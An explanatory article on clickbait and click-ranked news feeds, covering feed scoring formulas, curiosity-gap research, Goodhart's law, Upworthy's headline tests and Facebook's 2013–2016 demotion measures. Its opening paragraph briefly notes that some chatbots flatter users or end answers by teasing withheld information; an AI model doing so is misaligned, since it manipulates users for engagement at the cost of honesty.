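# Clickbait, click-trained news feeds and the attempts to demote it, from Upworthy to chatbot teasers

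## How a feed ranked by predicted clicks works, and what clickbait is

Clickbait is a headline that gets clicks by withholding what the article is about or by exaggerating it. In the early 2010s many online publishers (sites or Pages that post links to a feed to attract readers) wrote such headlines for Facebook, because the order of posts in its News Feed largely determined what each user saw. Between 2013 and 2017 Facebook tried several times to rank clickbait lower, and publishers kept adjusting. This is an example of a wider problem, in which a system built to raise a measurable number fails to improve what its builders cared about, or makes it worse. Chatbots have recently raised a similar worry, because some flatter their users and some end an answer by hinting at information they left out.

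### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Feed ranking orders posts for each user by a score based on predictions of what that user will do with each post. *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat* (Mosseri, 2018), by the head of News Feed at the time, lists four elements: the inventory of available stories, the signals about them, the predictions, and a relevancy score. Facebook (2021) later described the process in engineering detail. Its numbers come from a system that postdates the main fight over clickbait, but the outline is the same.

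The system first collects the posts that Juan's friends, Groups and Pages have shared since his last login. It adds older posts that he never reached, and posts he has already seen where his friends have since started a conversation. An average user has more than 1,000 of these candidate posts a day. A lightweight model narrows them to about 500.

For each of these, the system separately predicts the probability of each thing Juan might do, such as liking the post, commenting on it or sharing it. The models calculate these probabilities from attributes like the type of post, its age, and how often Juan has interacted with its author. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan summarizes the method as one question: how did users like this one engage with posts like this one?

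The system then weights the predictions and adds them up:

V = w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + wₖYₖ

Each Y is the probability of one action, and each w is how much that action counts. An action that Juan hardly ever takes has a probability near zero, so it barely changes the total. Posts appear in the feed in order of V, highest first, after a last pass breaks up runs of the same kind of content. Facebook says it chooses the weights partly by surveying people about what they found meaningful or worth their time. The weights can still be badly wrong. Narayanan reports from leaked documents that a reshare counted thirty times as much as a like in the formula Facebook introduced in 2018. Two years later Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

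Facebook can also demote a post, which lowers its rank without removing it. The effect on the post's reach is hard to guess in advance. In a simplified simulation that Narayanan ran, a 10% cut in the chance that users saw a post hardly changed how far it spread, while a 20% cut reduced its reach to a tenth.

Whatever Juan does with the posts, including scrolling past them, becomes data for the next round of predictions. Small differences can grow this way. Narayanan argues that if one post is 10% more engaging than another, the ranking will reflect and compound that difference, and the more engaging post may end up with a hundred times the reach.

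The simplest feed of this kind ranks by predicted clicks alone, so its score has one action and one weight. YouTube came close to this before 2012, when it optimised for click-through rate, the share of people shown a link who click it. Clickbait thumbnails became so common that it switched to watch time. Facebook's score has many more terms, but a reader still has to click a link to reach the article. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, still lists a prediction of whether the user will click through to an outside website, paired with one of how long the user will stay there. Twitter's feed is built in a similar way. The formula it published in 2023 multiplies predicted probabilities by weights and sums them, as Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* xAI's *X algorithm*, the 2026 code for the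 same network under its new name, also ends with a weighted combination of predicted engagements.

### Withholding and exaggerating

One of the two forms of clickbait works by leaving out the fact that would let readers decide whether they care. A much-cited example is a video first titled "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which gives the speaker and the subject. Upworthy, a pioneer of the style, changed the title to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", so readers had to click to find out what "this" was. The trade name for the technique is the curiosity gap, the gap between what readers learn from a headline and what it makes them want to know.

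An exaggerated headline names its subject but overstates what the article says about it. An invented example is "Scientists Prove Coffee Prevents Dementia" above an article about one small study that found a weak correlation. Facebook's 2016 and 2017 definitions made much the same distinction between headlines that leave out the subject and headlines that exaggerate it. Anyone can spot a missing subject from the headline alone, but catching an exaggeration usually requires reading the article too.

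### Curiosity as an itch

Withholding information works only if people mind not having it. Mostly they don't, because they rarely think about what they don't know. Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, proposed that the discomfort begins when a person perceives a gap in their own knowledge. He treated curiosity as a form of deprivation, closer to hunger than to a love of learning. He wanted the theory to explain why curiosity is intense, passes quickly, goes with impulsive behaviour and tends to disappoint when satisfied. These features suit a publisher who needs a click in the second or two before a reader scrolls on, since the disappointment comes after the click has been counted.

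The missing information doesn't have to be useful, either. *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information* (Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2021) defines an information gap as a question that someone is aware of but cannot answer with certainty. In five experiments, 2,361 participants were offered answers that could not help with any decision, such as the solution to a riddle. They were more inclined to get the answer when the question seemed more important and when the gap had opened more recently. A headline with a link under it raises a question and offers the answer at the same moment.

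The theory also predicts that people are most curious about a topic when they know part of it, because those who know almost nothing can't tell what they are missing and those who know almost everything have little left to learn. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known evidence, an experiment in which participants read 40 trivia questions and rated their confidence in each answer and their curiosity about it. Curiosity peaked at moderate confidence. Frede's team then ran two experiments with about 500 people each, and found that just telling participants they knew a third or two thirds of the material on a topic made them more likely to read a chapter about it. A rival theory holds that complete novelty attracts people most, and some recent work treats each theory as correct in different circumstances, depending on how useful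 people expect the information to be.

Headlines seem to draw the most clicks when they hold back some information but not too much. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) started from conflicting evidence: of nine published results comparing curiosity-style headlines with plain ones, three were significantly negative, two were positive and four showed no clear effect. The paper scored headlines by how concrete their words were ("tomato" is very concrete, "idea" is not) and reanalysed 8,977 headline experiments from Upworthy. More concrete headlines won more clicks when the competing headlines were vague, but fewer when they were already concrete. Concreteness is only a rough stand-in for how much a headline gives away, but the result is evidence against the idea that publishers could keep raising clicks by saying less and less.

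### Two headlines for one article

Suppose a newspaper has an article about a council's decision to close two branch libraries. The numbers below are made up for illustration. An editor writes two headlines, "Council Votes to Close Elm Street and Harbour Libraries" and "The Council Just Voted on Something You Use Every Week", and the feed shows each to 1,000 people. A reader counts as satisfied if they would say afterwards that the article was worth the time.

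| | Clear headline | Vague headline |
|---|---|---|
| People shown it | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clicks | 20 | 40 |
| Click-through rate | 2% | 4% |
| Satisfied readers | 14 | 10 |
| Readers who clicked and were not satisfied | 6 | 30 |

A feed that ranks by clicks promotes the vague headline because it gets twice as many. Yet the vague headline leaves fewer people satisfied in total, not just as a share of those who clicked. Some library users scrolled past because they didn't know the story concerned them, and many people who clicked had hoped for something else. The table also leaves out the people who didn't click. The 960 who passed over the vague headline learned nothing from it, but the 980 who passed over the clear one could still learn that two libraries were closing.

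A feed could rank the clear headline higher by also counting satisfied readers. If each click has a weight of a and each satisfied reader a weight of b, the clear headline scores 0.020a + 0.014b and the vague one 0.040a + 0.010b, so the clear one ranks higher only if b is more than five times a. Setting those weights is easy, but platforms have much less data on satisfaction, because they can record every click but survey only a few people. Narayanan quotes YouTube researchers who explained in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, even though they also had surveys and thumbs-up buttons, because they had orders of magnitude more data on watching.

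### Proxy failure and Goodhart's law

The click in this example is a proxy, a measurable signal that a system optimises in place of its real aim. Platforms use proxies because they can't work out from their real aims, such as keeping people content enough to return next year, which post to show Juan at 8:15 this morning. Proxy failure occurs when optimising a proxy raises it but does not further the real aim, or harms it. The term comes from *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which identifies the pattern in fields from neuroscience to ecology and notes that the failure is often only partial.

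The older name for this pattern is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish two cases which that wording blurs. Under a weak Goodhart's law, pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, while under a strong one it does harm. The library example is the strong kind because the vague headline satisfied only 10 readers; it would be the weak kind if that headline had also satisfied 14. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. Harm is more likely when that distribution has a long tail, which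 for a feed would mean a few headlines whose clicks are far out of proportion to their worth.

Ranking by a proxy isn't always a mistake. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a small model in which the true value is the sum of two goods, x and y, but the proxy counts only x. Resources are limited, so 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising the proxy drives y to zero and x to about 4.25, for a total of about 4.25. This is a loss for someone who started with 3 of each good, a total of 6, but a slight gain for someone who started with 2 of each, a total of 4. Similarly, an unsorted feed might improve when its owner first ranks it by clicks, and get worse only as the owner keeps optimising for them.

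A proxy can mislead for two reasons, which call for different remedies. One is that the measure was imperfect from the start. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) models such a measure as the goal plus random noise. Selecting the highest scores also selects for noise that happened to raise them, so the winners are predictably worse than their scores suggest. This would happen in a feed even if every editor were scrupulous, because some honest headlines are ambiguous by accident and the feed would rank them higher. A more accurate measure reduces the problem, but no measure avoids it entirely.

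The other reason is that people learn to exploit the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the adversarial variant, in which someone acts on the measure with different goals from the person who set it. Publishers who once wrote ambiguous headlines by accident then start writing them as standard practice. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) makes much the same distinction between the two reasons. A proxy falls short of its goal because time and resources are finite, and competition then makes it less accurate, since competitors target any measure that decides who wins. A more accurate measure may not help for long, because competitors can study the new one too.

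### Three conditions for the exploited kind

An imperfect proxy becomes an exploited one only in certain circumstances. For clickbait, three things have to be true:

1. Publishers can raise the signal without serving the reader.
2. Doing so is cheaper than improving quality.
3. Some process, human or automatic, finds the way.

*Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) assumes the first two in a game-theoretic model where creators compete for a platform's recommendations. In the model, quality and gaming tricks both raise engagement, but only quality benefits the user, and tricks take less effort per unit of engagement. These assumptions are plausible for headlines, since an editor can rewrite one in a minute and a reporter may need a week to improve the article. They are still assumptions, and a platform can try to make them false by looking for a signal that is harder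 to raise with an empty article, or by demoting clickbait so heavily that it is no longer the easier way to get engagement.

The third condition is easy to overlook because the word "gaming" suggests a schemer. There often is one, but a publisher can also run an A/B test, showing different headlines to randomly chosen groups and keeping whichever gets more clicks, without anyone intending to mislead. Automatic selection can have more extreme results in advertising. Narayanan says the ads with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus under news articles are almost certainly a result of optimising click-through rates, which advertisers have since learned to exploit. So few people click on any ad that if 0.1% click on a disgusting one, perhaps out of morbid curiosity, the software counts it as a success, and it doesn't count the people who hit the back button when they see it.

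## 2012–2013: how publishers learned to write headlines for clicks

Eli Pariser and Peter Koechley founded Upworthy in March 2012 because they worried about feeds that favour posts people are likely to click. Pariser's book *The Filter Bubble*, published the year before, had argued that such feeds would bury serious subjects, since people press Like on a friend's marathon more readily than on a headline about deaths in Darfur. According to *The king of content* (2014), a profile in the Columbia Journalism Review, the two wanted serious subjects to draw enough clicks for the feeds to favour them. Upworthy's staff, known as curators, looked for other people's videos and infographics, embedded them on the site and gave them new headlines.

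The founders already had a success to copy. MoveOn.org, the progressive campaign group that Pariser had run, had reposted the video "Zach Wahls speaks about family", in which a young man testifies about growing up with two mothers, under a new title. *How Upworthy Makes Important Content Sharable* (Stempeck, 2012) describes a talk in which Koechley criticized the old title because viewers didn't yet know who Zach was and might not care about family. Angie Aker of MoveOn came up with the new title, which was about two lesbians and their baby. Later accounts often credit Upworthy with the change, but CJR places it before the company existed.

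The video had about a million views under its first title. Under the second it got 17 million according to CJR, or 20 million more according to Stempeck. MoveOn promoted the video to its own followers at the same time as it changed the title, so nobody knows how much of the increase came from the new title.

### Twenty-five headlines and a test

Upworthy required its curators to write 25 new headlines for every item. The number came from The Onion, the satirical newspaper where Koechley had been managing editor. Writers there dashed off 25 headlines, and in the pitch meeting the staff assumed that 20 were useless and that the other five might become articles. UCreative's *Upworthy Creates 25 Headlines per Article. Should You?* (2014) reprints the curator Adam Mordecai's explanation that by about the twenty-first headline, the writer is desperate enough to try something odd. With practice,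 Mordecai could finish the list in 15 minutes.

In November 2012 Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, printed one of these lists. It was for a video of Congressman Luis Gutierrez attacking an Arizona immigration law in the House, with photographs of celebrities as props. One candidate headline began "What's Wrong With Arizona's 'Show Me Your Papers' Law?" Upworthy chose "What Are Selena Gomez And Justin Bieber Doing In The House Of Representatives?", which mentions two celebrities but not the law the video is about.

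Laboratorium's *The Simple Distinction That Will Completely Change How You Think About Upworthy*, a November 2013 blog post critical of the site, distinguishes interesting headlines from mysterious ones. "Millennial Flummoxes His Bullies by Quoting Gandhi" is interesting and still lets readers judge whether the post is for them. Some will decide it isn't and won't click, so a publisher who counts clicks can gain some of those readers by hiding the subject.

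Upworthy relied heavily on tests to choose its headlines. *The Upworthy Research Archive* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs the process from the company's databases and interviews with seven current and former employees. Curators and editors combined their favourite headlines with images into "packages", usually four or five per test. When someone opened a page on Upworthy's site, the software picked one package at random and placed it in the sidebar or at the bottom of the page. It counted how many people were assigned each package and how many clicked. The site ran only one test at a time.

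An editor watched the counts on a dashboard and stopped the test when the result seemed clear enough. The editor could then publish the winner or a different package, or write new ones and test again. The dashboard at first showed exact figures, but Upworthy decided these swayed the curators too much and replaced them with labels like "bestish" and "very likely worse". Nitsuh Abebe reported this in New York magazine in March 2014, in a passage quoted by the blog Balloon Juice.

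The chosen package then went out on Facebook, through the Pages of Upworthy and its partner organisations. Stempeck reports that Facebook supplied about 90% of the traffic in Upworthy's tests.

### Growth and "viral math"

Upworthy expected 7 million visitors in October 2012, when it was seven months old and had about a dozen employees. Nieman Lab reported that it had 10 million a month by June 2013. Its monthly audience peaked at 87 million late that year. CJR dates the peak to December, but Upworthy later gave NPR figures that showed 68 million visitors that month, so the peak must have come earlier.

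Upworthy drew this audience with few posts. In December 2013 it published 246 items, while The New York Times published 7,000 and Yahoo's news network 130,000. An Upworthy post got 75,000 Facebook likes on average, about twelve times as many as a post from any other news organisation.

The financial journalist Felix Salmon offered an explanation in CJR's *Viral math* (2014). Suppose an article gets 1,000 views from a site's regular readers. If 1% of them share it, each with 100 friends, then 1,000 new people see the link. If 10% of those click, the article gains 100 views. Some of these new readers share it too, which brings 10 more views, and after that the process fizzles out. The number that matters is the product of three things:

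R = S × F × C

S is the share of readers who share the article, F is the number of friends each of them has, and C is the share of those friends who click the headline. In the example, R is 0.01 × 100 × 0.1, or 0.1. Each round of readers is R times the size of the last. If R is below 1, sharing adds R/(1 − R) views for every original one. If R is above 1, each round is larger than the one before. Salmon's example of this was an article that 5% of readers share with 200 friends each, a quarter of whom click, which gives an R of 2.5.

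The formula helps explain why a publisher would work so hard on headlines. The table shows what happens, starting from 1,000 original views, if a better headline raises C by a tenth.

| R with the old headline | Extra views from sharing | Extra views with 10% more clicks | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 111 | 124 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 667 | 786 | 18% |
| 0.8 | 4,000 | 7,333 | 83% |

When a better headline raises the click rate, an article that hardly anyone shares gains readers in about the same proportion, while one already close to going viral gains several times more.

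Salmon then added a fourth factor, the chance that Facebook shows a shared link to a given friend, which he called the Facebook throttle. Facebook judged what people wanted partly by what they clicked, so a headline with a high C also raised this chance. If a headline doubled C and Facebook responded by showing the link to twice as many friends, R would quadruple. Salmon thought Facebook was misreading the clicks, because people often clicked only to find out what a friend had posted. He predicted that Facebook would put a stop to this, and by then Upworthy's traffic was already falling.

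He invented his figures for illustration, and the model is crude. People share friends, and an article runs out of people who might like it, so R can't stay above 1 for long. The headline was also only one cause of Upworthy's growth. Each curator posted only five or six items a week, choosing ones that had moved them, and Facebook was sending more readers to publishers of all kinds in the autumn of 2013. But the double effect of a click follows from how the feed worked, and publishers could benefit from it without knowing the formula.

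Other publishers saw the results and copied the style. Salmon mentions ViralNova and Distractify, and CNN tried it for a while on hard news. CNN horrified readers with a tweet that said a 14-year-old girl had stabbed her little sister 40 times and that the reason would shock them. By June 2014, Poynter (2014), a training institute for journalists, was teaching the techniques with 15 recent Upworthy headlines as examples.

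### The Upworthy Research Archive

Most companies keep their A/B tests private, but Upworthy's became public because Good Worldwide, which merged with it in 2017, gave the records to researchers. Matias and colleagues used them to build an archive covering January 24, 2013 to April 30, 2015. It contains 32,487 experiments with 150,817 arms, where an arm is one package in one test. The software assigned viewers to packages 538,272,878 times, and 8,182,674 of these assignments led to a click, a rate of about 1.5%.

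Those totals show that a single test was only a rough guide to which headline was better. An average arm had about 3,570 viewers and 54 clicks, and chance alone will often move a count of that size by seven or more. If one headline was truly 10% better than another, a test with average arms would put them in the wrong order about three times in ten. Upworthy's editors also didn't work out in advance how many viewers they needed, and they stopped when they felt satisfied. They could recognise a very weak or very strong headline, but many narrow wins must have been luck. Researchers can get more reliable results by pooling thousands of tests.

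They first had to deal with a fault in the data. Dean Eckles and Garrett Johnson noticed that some tests had split viewers between the arms less evenly than random assignment should. In a correction published in December 2024, Matias and colleagues reported that 7,004 tests, or 22% of the total, were probably not properly randomised. All of them ran between June 25, 2013 and January 10, 2014.

The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages so that a busy site doesn't have to build each one afresh. Upworthy's software picked packages at random, but the cache seems to have saved a page with one package and served that copy to everybody until it expired, then done the same with the next. One headline might have gone to the morning's visitors and another to the afternoon's, so a difference in clicks could reflect who was online. This remains the best guess, because no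 record of the cache's settings survives. Matias reported in June 2024 that the team had alerted the seven groups that had published causal findings from the archive. All of them repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none had to change a conclusion in any important way.

The fault is a bigger problem for the history of Upworthy itself, because the suspect months include the company's steepest growth, from about 10 million monthly visitors to 87 million. If the explanation is right, the winners that editors picked during that period depended partly on the time of day.

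Even the valid tests took place on Upworthy's own pages, not on Facebook, so they are limited evidence about the feed. The people in them had already come to Upworthy, often by clicking one of its headlines on social media, so they probably liked the style more than most. The package appeared beside an article, with no friend's name attached and no feed of other posts around it, and some people never scrolled far enough to see it. Click rates on Facebook may have been quite different. At the sidebar's rate of 1.5%, instead of the 25% that Salmon supposed, even his runaway article would have an R of only 0.15. The archive also doesn't record whether people shared an article after clicking, how long they stayed, or whether they were glad they had come.

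### Do curiosity gaps win clicks?

In a 2012 blog post, *Why The Title Matters More Than The Talk*, Upworthy advised balancing vagueness and detail in headlines: "Too vague, and nobody cares. Too specific, and nobody needs to click." Researchers who compared curiosity-style headlines with plain ones mostly treated each headline as one type or the other, and their results disagreed.

Aubin Le Quéré and Matias collected the earlier experiments. Scacco and Muddiman (2019) tested question headlines and "forward references", which use a word such as "this" for something that only the article explains. Among 2,057 people in the lab, questions very slightly reduced interest in reading and forward references had no clear effect. Janét and colleagues (2020) found no significant effect of either kind of headline on what 900 people picked from a list. In an experiment by Molina and colleagues (2021)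 with 150 people, clickbait headlines led to less reading. By contrast, Menon and Soman (2002) found that giving 131 people less information made them more interested. In field tests by Lai and Farbrot (2014), question headlines got more clicks in one comparison and had mixed effects in another.

These experiments varied in what they counted as a curiosity headline. The Engaging News Project's *clickbait headlines*, an account of a similar experiment, includes the example "How 'Kooky' is Trump's Keystone Pipeline Proposal?" Readers of that headline know the politician and the project and lack only the verdict, while Upworthy's headlines often gave them much less information.

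Aubin Le Quéré and Matias therefore scored each headline's concreteness from 0 to 5 by averaging existing ratings of its words, taken from a list of about 40,000. Any named person, place or organisation counted as a 5. They ignored most common function words but kept "this", "they" and others that writers use to withhold information. As a check, 176 people rated 320 of the headlines, and their average ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61. The scores are accurate enough for comparing thousands of headlines, but not for judging a single one.

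They then compared only headlines that ran in the same test with the same picture. This gave them 8,977 comparisons containing 35,910 headlines. The journal had accepted their plan before they ran the final analysis, so they couldn't adjust the hypotheses to fit the results. They also appear to have left out the faulty months. They started with 17,867 of the 22,743 tests reserved for confirming hypotheses, about the proportion that remains once those months are removed.

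The result depends on how concrete the headlines in a test were on average. Call that average M. In the fitted model, the effect of making one headline more concrete is

0.168 − 0.058 × M

measured in the logarithm of the odds of a click, for an increase of two standard deviations in concreteness. The expression is positive when M is small, reaches zero at about 2.9 and is negative after that. Near the crossing point the effect is too small to tell from zero, which leaves three ranges.

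| Average concreteness of the test | Share of tests | Effect of a more concrete headline |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2.58 | 8.7% | More clicks |
| 2.58 to 3.06 | 40.4% | No significant difference |
| Above 3.06 | 50.9% | Fewer clicks |

The differences are small even at the extremes. In the test with the vaguest headlines, the model predicts that 0.91% of viewers would click a more concrete headline and 0.86% a less concrete one, a difference of one click for every 2,000 people. In the test with the most concrete headlines, it predicts that 1.17% would click the less concrete headline and 1.06% the more concrete one. An editor could hardly have detected differences this small in a single test, but they would add up over hundreds of posts, and by Salmon's arithmetic, sharing could magnify them.

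More surprisingly, the table shows that Upworthy's headlines were far more often too specific to get the most clicks than too vague, even though the site was famous for withholding information. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias point out that its visitors may have had an unusual taste for mystery. But if other audiences were similar, a publisher who started with ordinary newspaper headlines and followed the click counts would have made them vaguer for a long time before this stopped bringing in more clicks.

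The concreteness score can miss how much a headline withholds. "Selena Gomez", "Justin Bieber" and "House of Representatives" would all get the maximum of 5, although the headline that contains them hides its subject. "Zach Wahls" would also get a 5, though Koechley complained that nobody knew who he was. Upworthy randomized whole headlines rather than concreteness alone, so a more concrete headline may also have been longer, duller or more political. Most tests didn't cover the whole range from vague to concrete, so the inverted U is partly inferred from comparing tests of different stories. Even so, the inverted U explains why curiosity headlines won in some experiments and lost in others, which no single average effect could do.

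Banerjee and Urminsky (2025), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, used the same archive to test a broader set of wording features that earlier research and industry advice said should affect clicks. Taken together, the features did matter, but the advice was often an unreliable guide to whether a given feature would help or hurt. This fits the concreteness result, since leaving something out can help one headline and hurt another, depending on how concrete the headline already is.

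Gligorić and colleagues, whose results Matias summarises, compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines. Words like "she" and "they" raised the click rate, as did "a" and "an", while "we" lowered it. These results suggest how withholding worked in practice, since a writer who puts "she" or "a man" in place of a name leaves out a small detail. Making a headline easier to understand can also win clicks, without withholding anything. Todd Rogers, Hillary Shulman and David Markowitz found that headlines with shorter, more common words drew more readers at both Upworthy and The Washington Post, as Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) reports.

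### The best degree of vagueness

Upworthy's staff reached much the same conclusion about vagueness from their own tests. In 2014, Mordecai's list of advice included telling a story in the headline without giving it all away, followed by giving away as much as humanly possible. The site had gone too far at times. Pariser's example was a headline for a video about American health care. It began "His first 4 sentences are interesting. The 5th blew my mind", and the writer added that the fifth had also made them a little sick. NPR reported that Pariser gave the headline two out of ten.

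The best degree of vagueness also changed over time. In March 2014, while Abebe was visiting, Mordecai told the other curators that headlines which said exactly what the content was had started to beat curiosity-gap headlines. In the answer that UCreative reprints, the claim is only that descriptive headlines could usually tie with vague ones. One likely reason is that readers had seen too many imitations. Upworthy's later editors say the style lost its novelty around 2014. Claire Robertson and colleagues found a similar decline in the effect of negative words, as Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023) describes. Each negative word in an Upworthy headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a rate of 1% would become about 1.02%, and the effect weakened over the period the archive covers.

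A publisher that kept testing could follow these changes in taste, and could end up writing clearer headlines because they now drew more clicks, as vaguer ones once had. It still had to measure something other than clicks to learn whether readers had found the article worth opening. In February 2014 Upworthy announced that it would measure its audience in minutes of attention instead of page views.

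## 2013–2016: Facebook starts to measure what readers do after the click

Like Upworthy, Facebook couldn't tell from clicks alone whether readers were glad they had clicked. It first responded to the flood of viral posts in December 2013, by judging the publishers. *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (Kacholia and Ji, 2013) announced that News Feed would give more prominence to "high quality" articles and less to meme photos from other websites. Facebook's average referrals to media sites had risen by more than 170% in a year, and the people it surveyed generally preferred good articles about current events, sport or shared interests to the latest meme.

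The announcement didn't define quality. In an interview that Poynter quoted, the News Feed manager Lars Backstrom said Facebook judged an article's quality mostly by its publisher. This has an advantage over counting clicks, because publishers can't improve their score by rewriting a headline. But it penalizes good articles on low-scoring sites, and Poynter noted that marking down everything from BuzzFeed would also hurt its longer, more thoughtful pieces. Backstrom said Facebook wasn't targeting BuzzFeed, Upworthy or any other particular site, according to Nieman Lab's *This Week in Review* (2013).

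Mental Floss, which publishes trivia and historical facts, seems to have gained from the update. Poynter (2014) reported that the site's monthly visits from Facebook rose from 1.9 million in November to 3.7 million in December. But with the same update, Facebook also began to pay closer attention to how often people clicked on articles on their phones, so a teasing headline could still help a site that Facebook rated well.

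### August 2014: time away and the ratio of clicks to likes

Eight months later, in Facebook's *News Feed FYI*, El-Arini and Tang defined "click-baiting" as posting a link with a headline that encourages people to click without telling them much about what they will see. They acknowledged that News Feed had been giving such posts more reach because people clicked on them. The definition covered headlines that withhold information. Facebook did not add exaggeration to it until 2016.

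In an initial survey, Facebook found that 80% of the time people preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the full article. It didn't publish the questions or the number of people it asked. The result is consistent with the click data, since the vague library headline got the most clicks even though 96% of the people who saw it scrolled past.

Facebook introduced two signals to find such headlines. One was how long people stayed away after clicking a link. If they tended to spend time on the article, Facebook inferred that they had found it valuable, and if they tended to come straight back, that they hadn't. Chartbeat, a company that measures how long people read web pages, reported in *On the Facebook News Feed Algorithm Changes* that Facebook had already used time away to help set ad prices.

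Facebook could record how long readers stayed away after every click, without a survey. But time away from Facebook isn't quite reading time, because someone who opens an article and then answers the door can stay away as long as someone who reads it to the end.

The other signal was the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares. Suppose two links get 1,000 clicks each, and 80 readers like the first or discuss it with friends, but only 5 do so with the second. Facebook would take this as a sign that the second article had disappointed people.

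Will Cathcart of Facebook told Slate, in an interview reprinted by the NZ Herald, that people often like a post because the headline suits their politics, without opening the article. Facebook had therefore begun to separate likes made before a click from those made after it. If many people liked a post on sight but few liked it after reading, the article probably hadn't delivered what the headline promised.

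Cathcart conceded Pariser's old complaint that serious articles get few likes. The ratio of clicks to likes could make this problem worse, because an important article that many people read without liking would have the same high ratio as an empty one.

El-Arini and Tang also announced that Facebook would favour links in the standard format over links that publishers put in photo captions. The standard format shows a picture, a headline and often the first lines of the article, and this extra text narrows the curiosity gap whatever the headline says. In Facebook's studies, links in the standard format got twice as many clicks as links in photo captions. They were also easier to tap on a phone, so the extra information may not have been the reason.

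### Reading time in 2015 and 2016

Facebook's next change, in June 2015, was to count how long a post stayed on the screen in News Feed, whether or not the user clicked. This was meant to account for posts that people read but don't like or discuss. Yu and Tas (2015), in *Taking Into Account Time Spent on Stories*, gave the example of someone reading a cousin's long post about a trip and the comments on it. Facebook looked for posts that a person spent much longer on than most others in the same feed. It didn't use a fixed number of seconds because one person might spend ten seconds on a post out of interest and another because of a slow connection.

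This was a way to recognise silent interest, and it had little to do with clickbait. Facebook returned to measuring time after the click in April 2016, when *More Articles You Want to Spend Time Viewing* (Blank and Xu, 2016) announced that the company would predict how long each user would spend on an article after opening it. The prediction covered pages in Facebook's mobile browser and Instant Articles, which publishers posted directly to Facebook. Facebook could therefore observe reading much more closely than before, when it knew only how long people were gone.

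Blank and Xu guarded against two ways reading time could mislead. The clock started only when the page had fully loaded, so slow sites gained nothing from their loading time. Facebook also measured time "within a threshold" to avoid accidentally favouring long articles, which presumably means that minutes beyond some limit didn't count. Facebook didn't publish the limit or the weight of the new prediction. Ingram (2016) wrote in *What Does Facebook's Latest Algorithm Change Mean for Publishers?* that some outlets had lost as much as 40% of their Facebook traffic over about six months and that nobody outside the company knew why.

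### The library headlines, ranked by stays

Counting only the clicks that lead to a stay can reverse the ranking of the two library headlines. If every satisfied reader stays on the page and every other reader comes straight back, the clear headline gets 14 stays for every 1,000 people shown it and the vague one gets 10, even though the vague one gets twice as many clicks.

Real readers are less tidy. Some people who feel cheated stay for a while, perhaps looking for whatever the headline promised. Let s be the share of satisfied readers who stay and u the share of unsatisfied readers who stay. The number of stays is

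- clear headline: 14s + 6u
- vague headline: 10s + 30u

The clear headline ranks higher only if 4s is greater than 24u, so satisfied readers must be more than six times as likely to stay as unsatisfied ones. If 90% of satisfied readers and 20% of unsatisfied ones stay, the clear headline gets 13.8 stays on average and the vague one gets 15. The vague headline therefore ranks higher again, even though time is a fairly good guide to satisfaction in this example.

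A feed can also look at the share of clicks that lead to a stay. With the same numbers, that share is 69% for the clear headline and about 38% for the vague one. The clear headline scores higher on this measure whenever satisfied readers are even slightly more likely to stay than unsatisfied ones. A feed couldn't rank by this share alone, because an article with a single click would score 100% if that reader stayed, but it could demote articles for a low share.

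Facebook seems to have used both measures. In 2014 it looked at whether people who clicked tended to come straight back, which reflects the share of clickers who stayed. In 2016 it added a prediction of how likely someone was to click and then spend time reading, which is closer to the number who stayed. How well the two worked together would have depended on weights that Facebook did not publish.

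### Articles that take ten seconds

Suppose the newspaper also posts "Library Vote Moved to Thursday at 7 p.m." The article adds the room number and one sentence about the reason. Of 1,000 people shown the post, 30 click, and 27 of them find what they need and return to their feeds within ten seconds. If the feed counts a stay only after 15 seconds, and the tidy assumption holds for the first two posts, the three compare as follows:

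| | Clear headline | Vague headline | Short notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Satisfied readers | 14 | 10 | 27 |
| Stays of 15 seconds or more | 14 | 10 | 0 |

Ranking articles by how long people spend reading them can put a short article last even when it satisfies the most readers. Publishers noticed this problem as soon as Facebook announced the August 2014 update. Matt Galligan of Circa, a news service built around brief items, called the approach short-sighted, since "@Circa's whole goal is brevity but we're not click bait." Digiday, a trade publication about online media, wrote that the update was also likely to hurt Quartz, whose articles typically ran to about 400 words, For the Win at USA Today, which aimed for 300 or fewer, and The Onion, which had just published a 153-word satirical story about North Korea.

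Chartbeat answered that Facebook had probably set a very low threshold. Most page views on the internet get less than 15 seconds of attention, whatever the length of the article, and Facebook had spoken only of people who come "straight back". A short article with an accurate headline would very likely pass. This is a sensible guess about a number that Facebook didn't publish, but a threshold that low would also let through some vague headlines. If five seconds were enough, a headline would pass even if its readers took six seconds to realise that the article wasn't what they hoped for.

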